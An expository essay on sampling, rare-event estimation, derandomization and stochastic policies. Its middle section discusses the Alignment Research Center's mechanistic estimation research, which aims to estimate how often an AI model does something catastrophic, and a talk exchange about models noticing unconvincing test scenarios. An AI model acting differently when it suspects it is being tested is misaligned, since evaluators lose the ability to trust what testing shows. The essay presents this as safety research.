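Unlimited time does not always help either. Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010), in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*, constructed a distribution that an algorithm can sample, but whose conditional probabilities no algorithm can compute. Their sampler works roughly as follows:

1. Draw the number of a computer program at random, with small numbers more likely.
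2. Run the program, and after each step output one binary digit of a number X between 0 and 1.
3. Make every digit a fair coin flip, with one exception. If the program halts at step k, the kth digit is 0 with probability 2/3.

Suppose an agent learns X and wants to know which program produced it. Learning X multiplies the odds of a program that halts, relative to one that never halts, by either 4/3 or 2/3, depending on the halting program's special digit. The relative odds of two programs that never halt stay the same. An algorithm that could compute these conditional probabilities could therefore work out which programs halt, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

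Sampling does not get around this. Freer and colleagues show that if a sampler of finite strings finishes with probability 1, its probabilities are computable, because an agent can run the sampler on longer and longer strings of random bits until the finished runs account for nearly all the probability. Such a sampler for the program number given X would therefore make the impossible computation possible. Solomonoff's prior is different because some of its programs run forever without finishing their output.

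The theorem matters less to a bounded agent than the time rejection sampling takes. The proof depends on evidence with infinitely many digits. An agent that sees only the first 20 digits of X can match them by rejection in about a million tries. Ackerman and colleagues also prove that the conditional probabilities are computable when the evidence is discrete. The same holds for noisy measurements, which most real ones are, if the noise is independent and has a smooth enough distribution.

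### Choosing between acts

An agent can choose what to do without working out any probabilities. It draws n possible states of the world, s₁ to sₙ, and gives each act a the average utility it would have in them:

U(a) ≈ (1/n) Σ u(a, sᵢ)

It then picks the act with the highest average. If the act itself affects what happens, the agent draws separately for each act.

Suppose an agent loses 1 point by carrying an umbrella and 3 by getting wet, so it should carry the umbrella if the probability of rain is above 1/3. If the sampler produces rain 70% of the time, an agent that draws once makes the right choice 70% of the time, and one that draws ten times makes it 99% of the time. It would need many more draws if the probability of rain were close to 1/3, but then it would lose little on average by choosing wrongly. This is one reason people might do well with very few samples, as some psychologists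 think they do.

Rare disasters are the exception. An act might gain 1 point but have a one-in-a-million chance of losing 10 million, so that on average it loses 9 points. An agent that draws 738 samples will see no disaster more than 99.9% of the time, and will then go ahead.

### Faster ways to estimate rare events

In importance sampling, the agent draws from a different distribution q, under which the event is more common, and corrects for the change by weighting each draw:

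P(event) = average over draws from q of [p(x) ÷ q(x)] × (1 if the event happens, otherwise 0)

Wu and Hilton (2024) tested this in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, using three small language models with one, two and four layers. They generated random text from simple distributions and asked how often a model's top prediction for the next token (a word or part of a word) would be a particular token. The models were deterministic, so all the randomness came from the input, as in the samplers above. Wu and Hilton found the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, by running each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of text. The methods they compared were limited to 65,536 runs.

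Importance sampling did best, followed by a method that uses the model's activations just before the output. Both beat plain sampling. The second method splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent. This turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

However, Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that importance sampling often found no input that produced the rarest tokens, and so returned 0. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

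Parulekar and Liu instead divide the rare event into stages. A one-in-a-million event might consist of six stages that each have a one-in-ten chance given the one before. Their algorithm keeps a population of activations, discards those that fail to reach the next stage, copies the rest and varies the copies by Markov chain Monte Carlo. It did better than the recombination method on the one- and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. Recombination could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate. An agent facing a rare disaster may be better off overestimating the risk than underestimating it.

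### Reading the mechanism instead of running it

An agent that has its sampler's circuit or program can read it as well as draw samples. If an event requires three independent things to happen, each with a probability of one in a million, an agent that only draws would need about 10¹⁸ draws to see it. An agent that notices the independence by reading the circuit or program can estimate the three probabilities separately, with about 3 million draws in total, and multiply them.

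This example comes from *Competing with sampling* (2025) by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety. The center wants to estimate how often an AI model would do something catastrophic, even if the model has never done so in a test. Its "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that, given a suitable explanation of a mechanism, reading the mechanism is always at least as good as drawing samples from it.

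In the formal statement, M is a type of network, θ its parameters, x a random input and c a random context, such as the particular question being asked. For every M there should be an estimator G, and for every θ an explanation π not much longer than θ itself, such that

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x M_θ(c, x)]

The right-hand side is the squared error an agent would expect from averaging 1/ε² draws. G may run for about as long as those draws would take, which for ε = 0.05 is roughly the time of 400 runs of the network.

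The context is there to stop π from simply stating the answer. To do that, π would have to list the answers for every context, which would usually make it far too long. A second version of the principle requires that an algorithm can find π in about the time it took to train the network.

G must also be "mechanistic", a word the center has not managed to define. The idea is that G never assumes that inputs it has not checked resemble those it has. Suppose that a network takes n-bit inputs, that its structure suggests an average output of 0, and that G tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. G should then answer 100/2ⁿ, where a sampler would answer 1. If the network really does always output 1, the center expects there to be a short explanation, and G needs that explanation before it can say so. G may still choose at random which inputs to check, so a mechanistic estimator need not be deterministic.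 (The next section deals with deterministic estimates.)

Even if the principle is true, it does not contradict the hardness results of the previous section. G only has to match the accuracy of sampling, so it can output 0 for an event too rare to show up in 1/ε² draws. It can also use π, and it only has to do well on average over contexts.

The clearest success so far is with random networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and applies a fixed function to every number in the result. The paper's algorithm starts with the means and covariances of the inputs and approximates how each layer changes them. It also tracks some higher-order correlations, all without running the network on any input.

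They proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, this is faster than sampling by a factor of n, the width of the network. The proof covers networks whose fixed function is a polynomial. In experiments with more common networks of width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

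The advantage was largest for rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 draws take, the algorithm had a typical error under 30% for events with a probability of around one in 570,000. An agent that made 5,695 draws instead would have about a 1% chance of seeing such an event at all.

These figures count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports that the algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has yet optimized it for hardware. The center has also reported methods that compete with sampling for estimating the permanent of a random matrix of 1s and −1s, but these work on average over such matrices and do not solve the worst-case counting problem.

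The center is now running a public contest for better methods on random networks. One entry, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), reports a score 4.2 times better than the sampling benchmark. It runs every network on the same fixed, carefully spaced set of inputs, so an agent can evidently beat random draws without understanding much about the mechanism.

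Trained networks are much harder, because the correlations that the algorithm ignores can become important during training. The Alignment Research Center had made only partial progress on networks with one hidden layer in which only the final weights are trained when one of its researchers wrote *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). The researcher admits to not fully understanding a single non-trivial case of using this kind of learned structure, and says that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

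At a talk by Jacob Hilton (*Low probability estimation*, 2025), a listener asked why the chance of a disaster on ordinary inputs should be informative about the unusual inputs that worry people. Hilton replied that any method that trains a model on invented situations has this problem. Testers could randomize the details that they cannot make convincing, such as who is president in 2032, so that at least a few of the inputs would fool the model. A good estimator could then detect the small probability that results. This seems reasonable, but the testers still have to think of the right details to randomize.

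Cryptography raises a deeper objection. Most cryptographers think it is possible to scramble any program so thoroughly that no efficient reader can learn more from its code than from running it. An agent with a scrambled sampler could draw from it as easily as before, but would learn nothing more by reading its code. The center's answer is to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it forms, which doesn't help an agent that receives a finished sampler.

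## Derandomization: when a deterministic rule can replace chance

An agent that estimates the chance of rain from 738 draws needs new random bits for every draw. Derandomization replaces a randomized algorithm like this one with a deterministic one that uses a bounded amount of extra time or memory. If this is always possible with only a modest increase in either, a bounded agent never needs randomness to form an estimate, and any advantage of sampling must come from something else.

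### BPP and its promise version

BPP, short for bounded-error probabilistic polynomial time, contains the yes-or-no problems that some efficient randomized algorithm answers correctly with probability at least 2/3 on every input. The 2/3 is arbitrary, because an agent can repeat the algorithm and take the majority answer. After 1,000 runs, the probability that the majority is wrong is less than 1 in 10²⁴. Every problem in P is also in BPP, since a randomized algorithm doesn't have to use its randomness. Most complexity theorists expect the two classes to be equal.

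Questions about probabilities don't quite fit this definition. If an agent asks whether the probability of rain is above 0.5, sampling gives a reliable answer when the probability is 0.7 but not when it is 0.5000001. Promise-BPP allows for this by attaching a promise to each problem, such as that the probability is either at most 0.45 or at least 0.55. If the promise is false, the algorithm may give any answer. Promise-P is the corresponding class for deterministic algorithms.

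If promise-BPP equals promise-P, an agent can estimate a probability p without randomness. For each threshold t = 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9, it asks whether p is at least t + 0.05 or at most t − 0.05. If p is 0.43, the answer is yes at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and no from 0.5 upwards. At 0.4, neither condition holds, so the agent may get either answer. It then adds 0.05 to the highest threshold with a yes and gets 0.35 or 0.45, both within 0.1 of p. The agent can reduce the error by using more closely spaced thresholds.

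### Running a sampler on every seed

The usual way to remove the coins is a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic function G that stretches a short random seed into a long string. G "fools" a test T, an algorithm that reads the string and outputs 0 or 1, if

|P(T(G(s)) = 1) − P(T(r) = 1)| ≤ ε

where s is a random seed and r is a string of real coin flips. With a generator whose seed has only c log n bits, an agent can estimate the probability of an event as follows:

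1. Combine the sampler with a check for the event, which gives a single test T that outputs 1 when the event happens.
2. Go through all the seeds, stretch each one with G, and run T on the result.
3. Report the share of runs in which T output 1.

There are about nᶜ seeds, so the whole procedure takes polynomial time. For n = 1,000 and c = 2, the seed has 20 bits and the agent makes 1,048,576 runs. That is far fewer than the 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible inputs of the 300-bit card shuffler, but about 1,400 times as many as the 738 random draws. Polynomial-time derandomization can still be a worse choice than sampling for an agent with little time.

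No generator fools every test, because a test with enough time could list all 1,048,576 outputs and check whether a given string is among them. G only has to fool tests as small as the agent's own, and G itself may take longer to run than they do.

### Adleman's theorem: one string of coin flips for every input

Leonard Adleman proved in 1978 that a randomized algorithm could use the same coin flips for every input of a given size. Suppose the inputs have 20 bits, so there are about a million of them, and the algorithm errs on each with probability below one in ten million. Then at most about a tenth of the possible coin-flip strings fail on at least one input, and the rest work for every input. Adleman's proof covered algorithms that err in only one direction, and Charles Bennett and John Gill extended it to all of BPP in 1981.

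The same argument applies to samplers. By Hoeffding's bound, some fixed list of 14,002 draws gives the probability of every event that an agent can describe in 100 bits (about 10³⁰ descriptions) to within 0.05. An agent with this list built in could answer all of these questions without any further randomness, which is interesting for a brain or a trained network because its size is fixed. The bound proves that such a list exists but doesn't show how to find one. A slightly longer list drawn at random would almost certainly work, though nobody could check it against all 10³⁰ events.

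### Pseudorandom bits from hard functions

In *Hardness vs Randomness* (1994), Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson described a general way to build generators. They apply a hard-to-compute function f to many overlapping parts of the seed. For example, a 25-bit seed fills a five-by-five grid. Each polynomial of degree at most two modulo 5 picks out one cell in each column. There are 125 of these polynomials, and any two share at most two cells. Applying f to the five bits that each polynomial picks out turns 25 bits into 125. A real generator needs a much larger grid, since no function of five bits is hard to compute.

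The proof that the output looks random goes by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a small circuit can tell the output from coin flips. Andrew Yao had shown that another small circuit can then guess one of the output bits from the earlier ones, slightly better than chance.
2. Fix every seed bit that does not affect the guessed output bit. Each earlier output bit now depends on at most two bits that can still vary, so a table with four entries can replace it.
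3. The guessing circuit and these tables together form a small circuit that predicts f slightly better than chance. But f was supposed to be too hard for that.

Nisan and Wigderson needed a function that small circuits cannot predict much better than a coin flip. In 1997 Russell Impagliazzo and Wigderson showed that a much weaker kind of hardness is enough. They assumed that some yes-or-no problem solvable in 2^O(n) steps has no circuits smaller than 2^(εn), for some constant ε > 0 and all but finitely many n. Here a circuit fails if it is wrong on even one input. They amplified this hardness by taking the parity of the function's values at many related inputs. Even if small circuits err only occasionally on the original function, they can predict this parity little better than chance.

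If the assumption is true, seeds of O(log n) bits are enough, so P = BPP. Because the generator fools every circuit up to a given size, promise-BPP also equals promise-P.

### The hardness assumption after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 solve certain logical formulas faster than expected, but they don't refute Impagliazzo and Wigderson's assumption. That assumption needs only one hard problem among those solvable in 2^O(n) steps, such as predicting what an arbitrary program will output after 2ⁿ steps. To refute it, someone would have to find unexpectedly small circuits for every such problem. The new algorithms are much narrower and, as Computational Complexity notes, don't even give subexponential algorithms for all of NP.

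A proof that P = NP would also prove the assumption. There are far more yes-or-no functions of n bits than circuits of size 2^(n/2), so some functions have no circuit that small. If P equalled NP, an algorithm could find the first such function in a list of all the functions in 2^O(n) steps, and that function would be the hard one the generator needs.

P = NP would also directly imply that every problem in BPP can be solved efficiently without coin flips, by a theorem of Clemens Lautemann that Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) describes. A few shifted copies of the set of coin-flip strings that lead to "yes" can cover every possible string if nearly all strings lead to "yes", but not if almost none do. If P = NP, an efficient algorithm could determine whether such shifts exist.

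The refutation slightly supports the assumption. Hamid Jahanjou, Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola showed in 2015 that if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, some function computable in exponential time with the help of an NP solver has no linear-size circuits. This lower bound is still far weaker than the exponential one Impagliazzo and Wigderson need, and the general equality P = BPP remains unproved.

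Researchers have made more progress on deciding whether an algebraic circuit computes anything other than zero, which a randomized algorithm tests by plugging in random numbers. Kabanets and Impagliazzo proved in 2004 that if the permanent has no polynomial-size algebraic circuits, a deterministic algorithm can decide this in fewer than 2^(n^δ) steps for every δ above zero, as long as the circuit's polynomial has moderate degree. Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026 established that the permanent has no such circuits.

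### What a deterministic estimate leaves out

If promise-BPP equals promise-P, then for any efficient sampler, an efficient deterministic algorithm can estimate the probability of any efficiently testable event to within a fixed additive error, such as 0.05. Randomness is then not essential for forming beliefs such as "there is a 70% chance of rain".

A deterministic rule may not give useful estimates of the probabilities of single outcomes. If an agent runs its card shuffler on every 20-bit seed, it produces at most 1,048,576 of the roughly 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders. It will estimate the probability of any particular order as either 0 or at least 1/1,048,576, and neither is useful as a relative estimate. Computing the exact probability of a single outcome can still be as hard as any problem in #P.

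The agent also still needs the sampler. Even without randomness, it finds the probability of rain by generating possible tomorrows and counting the rainy ones, and it has no formula for the probability of each tomorrow. So derandomization weakens the claim that beliefs need chance much more than it weakens the claim that an agent can hold beliefs in a form it cannot evaluate.

An agent may also flip coins to search for something. If it can recognize success, the generator works here too, because the agent can try the seeds in order and stop at the first that succeeds. In other cases, the agent flips coins so that an opponent can't predict its choices. In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one of them wins if the choices match. A player that follows a known deterministic rule loses every round to an opponent that can run the same rule. A generator with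 a 20-bit seed barely helps, because each round rules out about half of the remaining seeds, and the opponent can usually identify the right one after a little over 20 rounds. The player needs real coin flips, or at least a long secret seed and a generator that the opponent cannot break.

### Bounded memory and the proof that L = BPL

The results so far are about time. For memory, the question now has a complete answer that rests on no unproved assumption.

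L is the class of yes-or-no problems that a deterministic machine can solve with O(log n) bits of working memory, where n is the length of the read-only input. For an input of a billion bits, log₂ n is about 30, so there is room for a few counters and pointers. The classes BPL and RL keep this memory limit but let the machine flip coins, and they require it to stop within a polynomial number of steps. A BPL machine must be correct with probability at least 2/3. An RL machine must never output yes when the correct answer is no, and must output yes with probability at least 1/2 when the correct answer is yes.

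A typical problem for such a machine is to estimate how likely a walker is to be at a given dot after n random steps on a graph of n dots joined by arrows. The machine can do this by sampling, using coin flips to simulate the random walk many times. This takes almost no memory, because the machine stores only the current dot, the number of steps and a tally.

A machine this small cannot store its coin flips. It reads each one once, and, as *taking passes at np versus l* (2011) explains, can recall a bit later only if it kept that bit in its limited memory. Nisan exploited this in a generator he published in 1990. It starts with a short block x and some hash functions h₁, h₂ and so on, which scramble blocks:

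G₀(x) = x

Gᵢ(x) = Gᵢ₋₁(x) followed by Gᵢ₋₁(hᵢ(x))

Each level doubles the output and adds to the seed only the few bits that describe one more hash function. The second half of the output is a function of the first, but by the time the machine reaches the second half, it stores almost no information about the first and so cannot detect the dependence. With 60-bit blocks, 30 levels and 120 bits per hash function, a seed of 3,660 bits produces about 64 billion bits.

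The seed needs about log² n bits, which is more than a machine with O(log n) bits can hold. Nisan showed that a deterministic machine with O(log² n) bits can simulate any BPL machine in polynomial time. Michael Saks and Shiyu Zhou reduced the memory to log^(3/2) n in 1995, although their method takes more than polynomial time. In 2021 William Hoza lowered their bound by a factor of √(log log n), which remained the record until 2026. For an input of 2³⁰ bits, ignoring constant factors, these three methods need 900, 164 and 74 bits of memory, compared with 30 for a coin-flipping machine.

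Hoza, in *Recent Progress on Derandomizing Space-Bounded Computation*, describes the common conjecture that removing the coins never costs more than a constant factor in memory. OpenAI proved it in *Exact derandomization of logarithmic space*, a paper dated 23 September 2026. The company released it on 6 October with several hundred other AI-written manuscripts, as Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reported the next day, and a version in the proof checker Lean followed by 15 October. The theorem is

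L = RL = BPL

*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) reports that the Lean statement covers multitape Turing machines that flip a fresh coin at each step and stop within polynomially many steps, however the coins land. The Lean statement omits the paper's numerical bounds.

The proof works with the possible memory states of the coin-flipping machine. The chance p of ending in "yes" from a given state is the chance e of a "yes" on the next step, plus the chance of moving to each other state multiplied by p for that state. If S is the matrix of these moves, then

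p = e + Sp, so p = (I − S)⁻¹e

Solving this directly would take too much memory, because there are polynomially many states. Saks and Zhou squared the matrix repeatedly to get the chances of moving between states in two steps, then four, then eight, and so on. The new proof instead moves probability out of S and into e in stages. According to Xie, each stage shrinks the largest entries by a fixed factor and at most doubles the number of states involved, so O(log n) stages are enough. All the random choices in the construction fit into O(log n) bits, so a deterministic machine can try every setting.

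The deterministic algorithm needs a constant factor more memory, and its running time stays polynomial, though the polynomial may be enormous. A machine with c log₂ n bits of memory has nᶜ possible memory settings, so multiplying its memory by ten can raise the bound on its running time to the tenth power. The proof also relies on eight constants, each "sufficiently large" compared with the last. Nobody is likely to run this algorithm. The next section shows that a constant factor in memory is decisive for a machine with a fixed number of memory states.

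L = BPL also doesn't apply to every sampler. In the OR-gate circuit for a large graph, each coin feeds many gates, so a machine that reads each coin only once would have to store most of them, which takes far more than logarithmic memory.

### Finding a number that is not a square

Searches show more clearly what chance contributes. Modulo 7, the squares of 1 to 6 are 1, 4, 2, 2, 4 and 1, so 1, 2 and 4 are squares and 3, 5 and 6 are not. For any odd prime p, exactly half of the numbers from 1 to p − 1 are non-squares. An agent can test a number a by computing

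a^((p−1)/2) mod p

which is 1 for squares and p − 1 for non-squares. For a prime near 10¹², repeated squaring makes this a matter of at most about 80 multiplications. An agent that tries random numbers therefore needs two tries on average, and will fail 20 times in a row only about once in a million searches.

The obvious deterministic method is to try 2, 3, 4 and so on until one is not a square. This usually succeeds quickly, but the search is longer for some primes. Modulo 311, every number up to 10 is a square, so the search ends at 11. To guarantee that the search is always short, someone has to prove that the smallest non-square is small for every prime.

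Eric Bach proved in 1990 that the search ends before 2(ln p)² if the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis is true. For p near 10¹², this bound is about 1,527. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a family of functions that determine, among other things, how evenly squares and non-squares are mixed among small numbers. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge obtained a 17.4-million-line Lean proof of the hypothesis from Anthropic's models, as Aaronson reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Several independent versions of Lean's core checker accepted the proof, according to Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026).

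For a prime p near 10³⁰⁰, ignoring constant factors, the best bound before 2026 limited the search to about 3 × 10⁴⁵ numbers. That bound goes back to work by David Burgess in 1957. OpenAI's October release included a proof that the relevant functions have no zeros in part of the region where the hypothesis rules them out. This limits the search to about (ln p)⁸ numbers, or 5 × 10²². The full hypothesis would lower the limit to about 954,000.

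The search did not change during this time. An agent that tried 2, 3, 4 and so on in 1990 would have found a non-square just as fast, but nobody could have guaranteed it. An agent that chose numbers at random had a guarantee for every prime from the start, and needed to know only that half the numbers are non-squares. Random choice can replace knowledge of how the solutions are arranged, which helps an agent with little time to study the problem.

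### Factoring, primes and spanning trees

A similar gap closed for factoring. In 1981, John Dixon gave a randomized algorithm that provably factors a number N in N^o(1) steps, which is less than any fixed positive power of N. The best deterministic bound was N^(1/5+o(1)) until October 2026, when *Deterministic Factoring in Time N^{o(1)}* (Rousseau, 2026) lowered it to N^o(1) as well. The method uses the counting technique that had just refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis to count the divisors of N that begin with given bits. An agent can use these counts to find a divisor one bit at a time.

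Chance still has an advantage in generating large primes. Near 10³⁰⁰, about one number in 691 is prime, so an agent can test random numbers until it finds one. A deterministic agent could test numbers in order, but even if the Riemann hypothesis is true, it only guarantees a prime within roughly √p × ln p, so the search could take up to about 10¹⁵³ tests. The next prime is probably much closer than that, but nobody has proved it.

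An agent that picks primes at random will get a different one each time. In 2011, Eran Gat and Shafi Goldwasser introduced pseudodeterministic algorithms, which flip coins but give the same output on nearly every run. Lijie Chen, Zhenjian Lu and colleagues found an efficient one for primes in 2023. For infinitely many lengths n, though perhaps not all, it outputs the same n-bit prime with high probability. At those lengths, two agents running it with separate coins would therefore usually get the same prime without communicating. An agent in an experiment may likewise be using chance even if it always gives the same answer.

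Chance sometimes saves time on problems that are already easy without it. Aaronson (2026), in *Bipartite matching is in NC!*, describes a June 2026 proof that a deterministic algorithm can find a perfect matching of n workers to n jobs, if one exists, in a number of parallel steps that grows only as a power of log n, with polynomially many processors. Randomized algorithms had done this since the 1980s. To decide whether a matching exists, they take the matrix with a 1 wherever a worker is qualified for a job, replace each 1 with a random number, and compute the determinant. The result is always zero if there is no perfect matching and almost never zero if there is one.

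The advantage can also be very small. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of roads that connects a group of towns. In the 1990s, David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan found a randomized algorithm that takes linear time on average. It picks about half the roads at random, finds the cheapest way to connect towns with those, and uses the result to discard most of the others. The best deterministic algorithm then known took about n × α(n) steps, where α grows so slowly that it is at most 4 for any input that would fit in the universe. Aaronson reports that Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved the decades-old problem of removing this factor in November 2026, with a deterministic linear-time algorithm whose main ideas came from AI.

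### Replacing a distribution with a simpler one

A generator replaces coin flips with bits that a bounded observer cannot tell from them. Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan showed in 2009 that an agent can sometimes replace its whole distribution in the same way. Their theorem applies to a distribution D on n-bit strings in which no outcome is too likely:

D(x) ≤ 2ᵗ ÷ 2ⁿ for every x

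If t is 0, D is uniform. If t is 10, no outcome is more than 1,024 times as likely as under the uniform distribution. D may otherwise be arbitrarily complicated, and need not have an efficient sampler or evaluator.

The theorem provides a simple function h, with values between 0 and 1, that stands in for D. One proof builds h by starting with a constant, then repeatedly looking for an efficient test that distinguishes h from a rescaled D and adding a small multiple of that test to h. Each correction brings h measurably closer to D, so after a limited number of them no test in the chosen class can distinguish the two. The number of corrections needed grows as a fixed power of 2ᵗ/ε, where ε is the difference that the tests are allowed to detect.

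An agent can sample from the new distribution by rejection, keeping a random string x with probability h(x), which takes about 2ᵗ tries. It can also estimate the probability of x, which is h(x) divided by the sum of h over all strings, because random strings give a close estimate of that sum. So when t is small, D has a substitute that an agent can efficiently sample and approximately evaluate. The substitute may give a particular outcome a very different probability than D does, but no test in the class can detect the difference. For an agent that cares only about events it can test, the substitute is as good as D. But the theorem shows only that a suitable h exists, and finding the tests that go into it may be hard.

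Many distributions that agents care about have too large a t for this to undermine the case for samplers. English text carries very roughly one bit of information per character, and computers commonly store each character in eight bits, so t is around 700 for a passage of 100 characters. Sampling by this method would take about 2⁷⁰⁰ tries. The OR-gate circuit that covers every graph on 20 dots has 380 output bits and only 210 coins, so some outcome must have a probability of at least 1/2²¹⁰, which makes t at least 170. The theorem gives no efficient substitute for that distribution, although the original circuit samples from it with 210 coin flips and a single layer of gates.

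## Finite memory: where stochastic policies beat deterministic ones

An agent that has formed its beliefs still has to act, and a short argument suggests that it never needs to act at random. Suppose again that carrying an umbrella costs 1 point, getting wet costs 3, and the probability of rain is 0.7. Carrying the umbrella then costs 1 point, and leaving it at home costs 2.1 on average. An agent that carries it with probability q expects to lose

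q × 1 + (1 − q) × 2.1

This is a straight line in q, and a straight line has its lowest point at one of its ends. No q between 0 and 1 can do better than both "always" and "never". In general, if δ(a) is the probability of choosing act a, p(s) the probability of state s, and U(a, s) the resulting utility, then

EU(δ) = Σ δ(a) × [Σ p(s) × U(a, s)]

The outer sum is a weighted average of the acts' values, so it never exceeds the largest of them. Randomizing therefore never helps, though it does no harm among acts tied for best.

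*Why Be Random?* (Icard, 2019) examines what this argument assumes. The agent must have a probability for every state, and the state must not depend on how the agent chooses, which excludes an opponent who can predict a deterministic choice. A less obvious assumption is that whatever the agent can do by flipping coins as it goes along, it can also do by picking a deterministic plan at random at the start. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that this is true of agents who remember everything they have seen and done. It can fail for an agent with limited memory, because the deterministic plans may need more memory than the agent has.

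A policy is a rule for acting. A deterministic policy gives one action for each situation, and a stochastic policy gives each action a probability.

### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver who leaves a bar late at night and has to take the second highway exit to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and a driver who passes both exits spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and the driver can't remember whether one has already gone by.

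The driver therefore has to follow the same rule at both exits. "Always exit" earns 0 and "always continue" earns 1, so no deterministic plan gets the driver home. A driver who continues with probability p at each exit gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p². The expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where the driver earns 4/3. Even a fair coin earns 1.25.

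The driver applies the same rule twice on one trip, which produces the p² term and makes the payoff nonlinear in p. Flipping a coin in the bar would not help, because it would only settle whether the driver always exits or always continues. Either way, the driver would never get home and would earn at most 1.

Piccione and Rubinstein give a proof, which goes back to John Isbell in 1957, that randomizing along the way can beat every deterministic plan only if the agent is absent-minded, meaning that it can face the same decision twice on one path without telling the two occasions apart. Other kinds of forgetting, such as losing information learned earlier, are not enough.

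A driver who reaches an exit can also estimate which exit it is. With p = 2/3, the driver reaches the first exit 300 times in 300 trips and the second 200 times, so the probability of being at the first is 0.6. This seems to be a reason to change the plan, because the best value of p is now 1/3 if the driver assumes that a new value would apply at both exits. Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox, because the driver knew from the start that an exit would come up and has learned nothing since.

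Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that there is no inconsistency. One argument for this, which Piccione and Rubinstein also work out, is that the driver controls only the choice at the present exit. Exiting now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 at the first exit, if the driver sticks to the plan at the next one, and 1 at the second, so it averages 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. The driver therefore has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein find both ways of reasoning attractive and think neither is always right.

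### Policies without memory

The driver's problem is a small partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The agent's actions earn rewards and change the environment's state, but the agent sees only an observation, which may be the same in several states. A memoryless policy chooses an action from the current observation alone. If every observation reveals the state, some deterministic memoryless policy is optimal. Otherwise, the best memoryless policy is generally stochastic (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2015, *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control*).

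In 1994, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan gave a simple example in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*. Two states look identical to the agent, which can press button A or B. In state 1, A earns R points and leads to state 2. In state 2, B earns R points and leads back to state 1. Pressing the wrong button loses the agent R points and leaves the state unchanged.

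An agent that always presses the same button earns R at most once and then loses R at every step. An agent that presses a random button breaks even on average. The difference can be as large as one likes, because R can be any number. But an agent that remembers its last action can do much better still by alternating. If R is 1 and each reward counts 10% less than the one before, the totals are:

| Policy | Total reward |
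|---|---|
| Best deterministic memoryless policy | −8 at most |
| Random button | 0 on average |
| Alternating buttons, which takes one bit of memory | 8 at least |
| Seeing the state | 10 |

Randomness makes up for part of the missing memory here, since the result with it falls halfway between those in the first and third rows. *Human-in-the-Loop Synthesis for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2018) likewise describes randomization as a way to simulate memory to some extent.

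*The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) proves that an agent never needs to act randomly after an observation that can come from only one state. Montúfar and colleagues show more generally that some optimal memoryless policy uses only limited randomness.

It is less clear how often stochastic policies have an advantage in practice. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (van Zuijlen and Antunes, 2025) cites several studies in which stochastic memoryless policies did better, but also a large benchmark that casts doubt on how general the advantage is. On 60% of the benchmark's problems, a method for finding memoryless policies came within 20% of the best result possible with unlimited memory. The paper also cites a proof that deterministic policies can come as close as desired to the best result if they use a long enough history.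 A bounded agent may also be unable to find the stochastic policy that would help it, since finding the best one is NP-hard.

The gain from randomizing can be small even where theory guarantees one. In an example from Icard, a driver will meet 35 stop signs at empty intersections. A police officer is watching each sign with probability 0.1, and the driver loses 20 points for a ticket. Stopping K times loses 1.1ᴷ points, because the wear on the car gets worse with each stop. The best plan is to stop 32 times and skip three signs, which loses 27.1 points on average, but the driver has to keep count. A driver with no memory loses 28.1 points by always stopping, an average of 71 by never stopping, and an average of 27.4 by skipping each sign with probability 0.1. Always stopping is only about 4% worse than the best plan, and randomizing recovers most of that difference.

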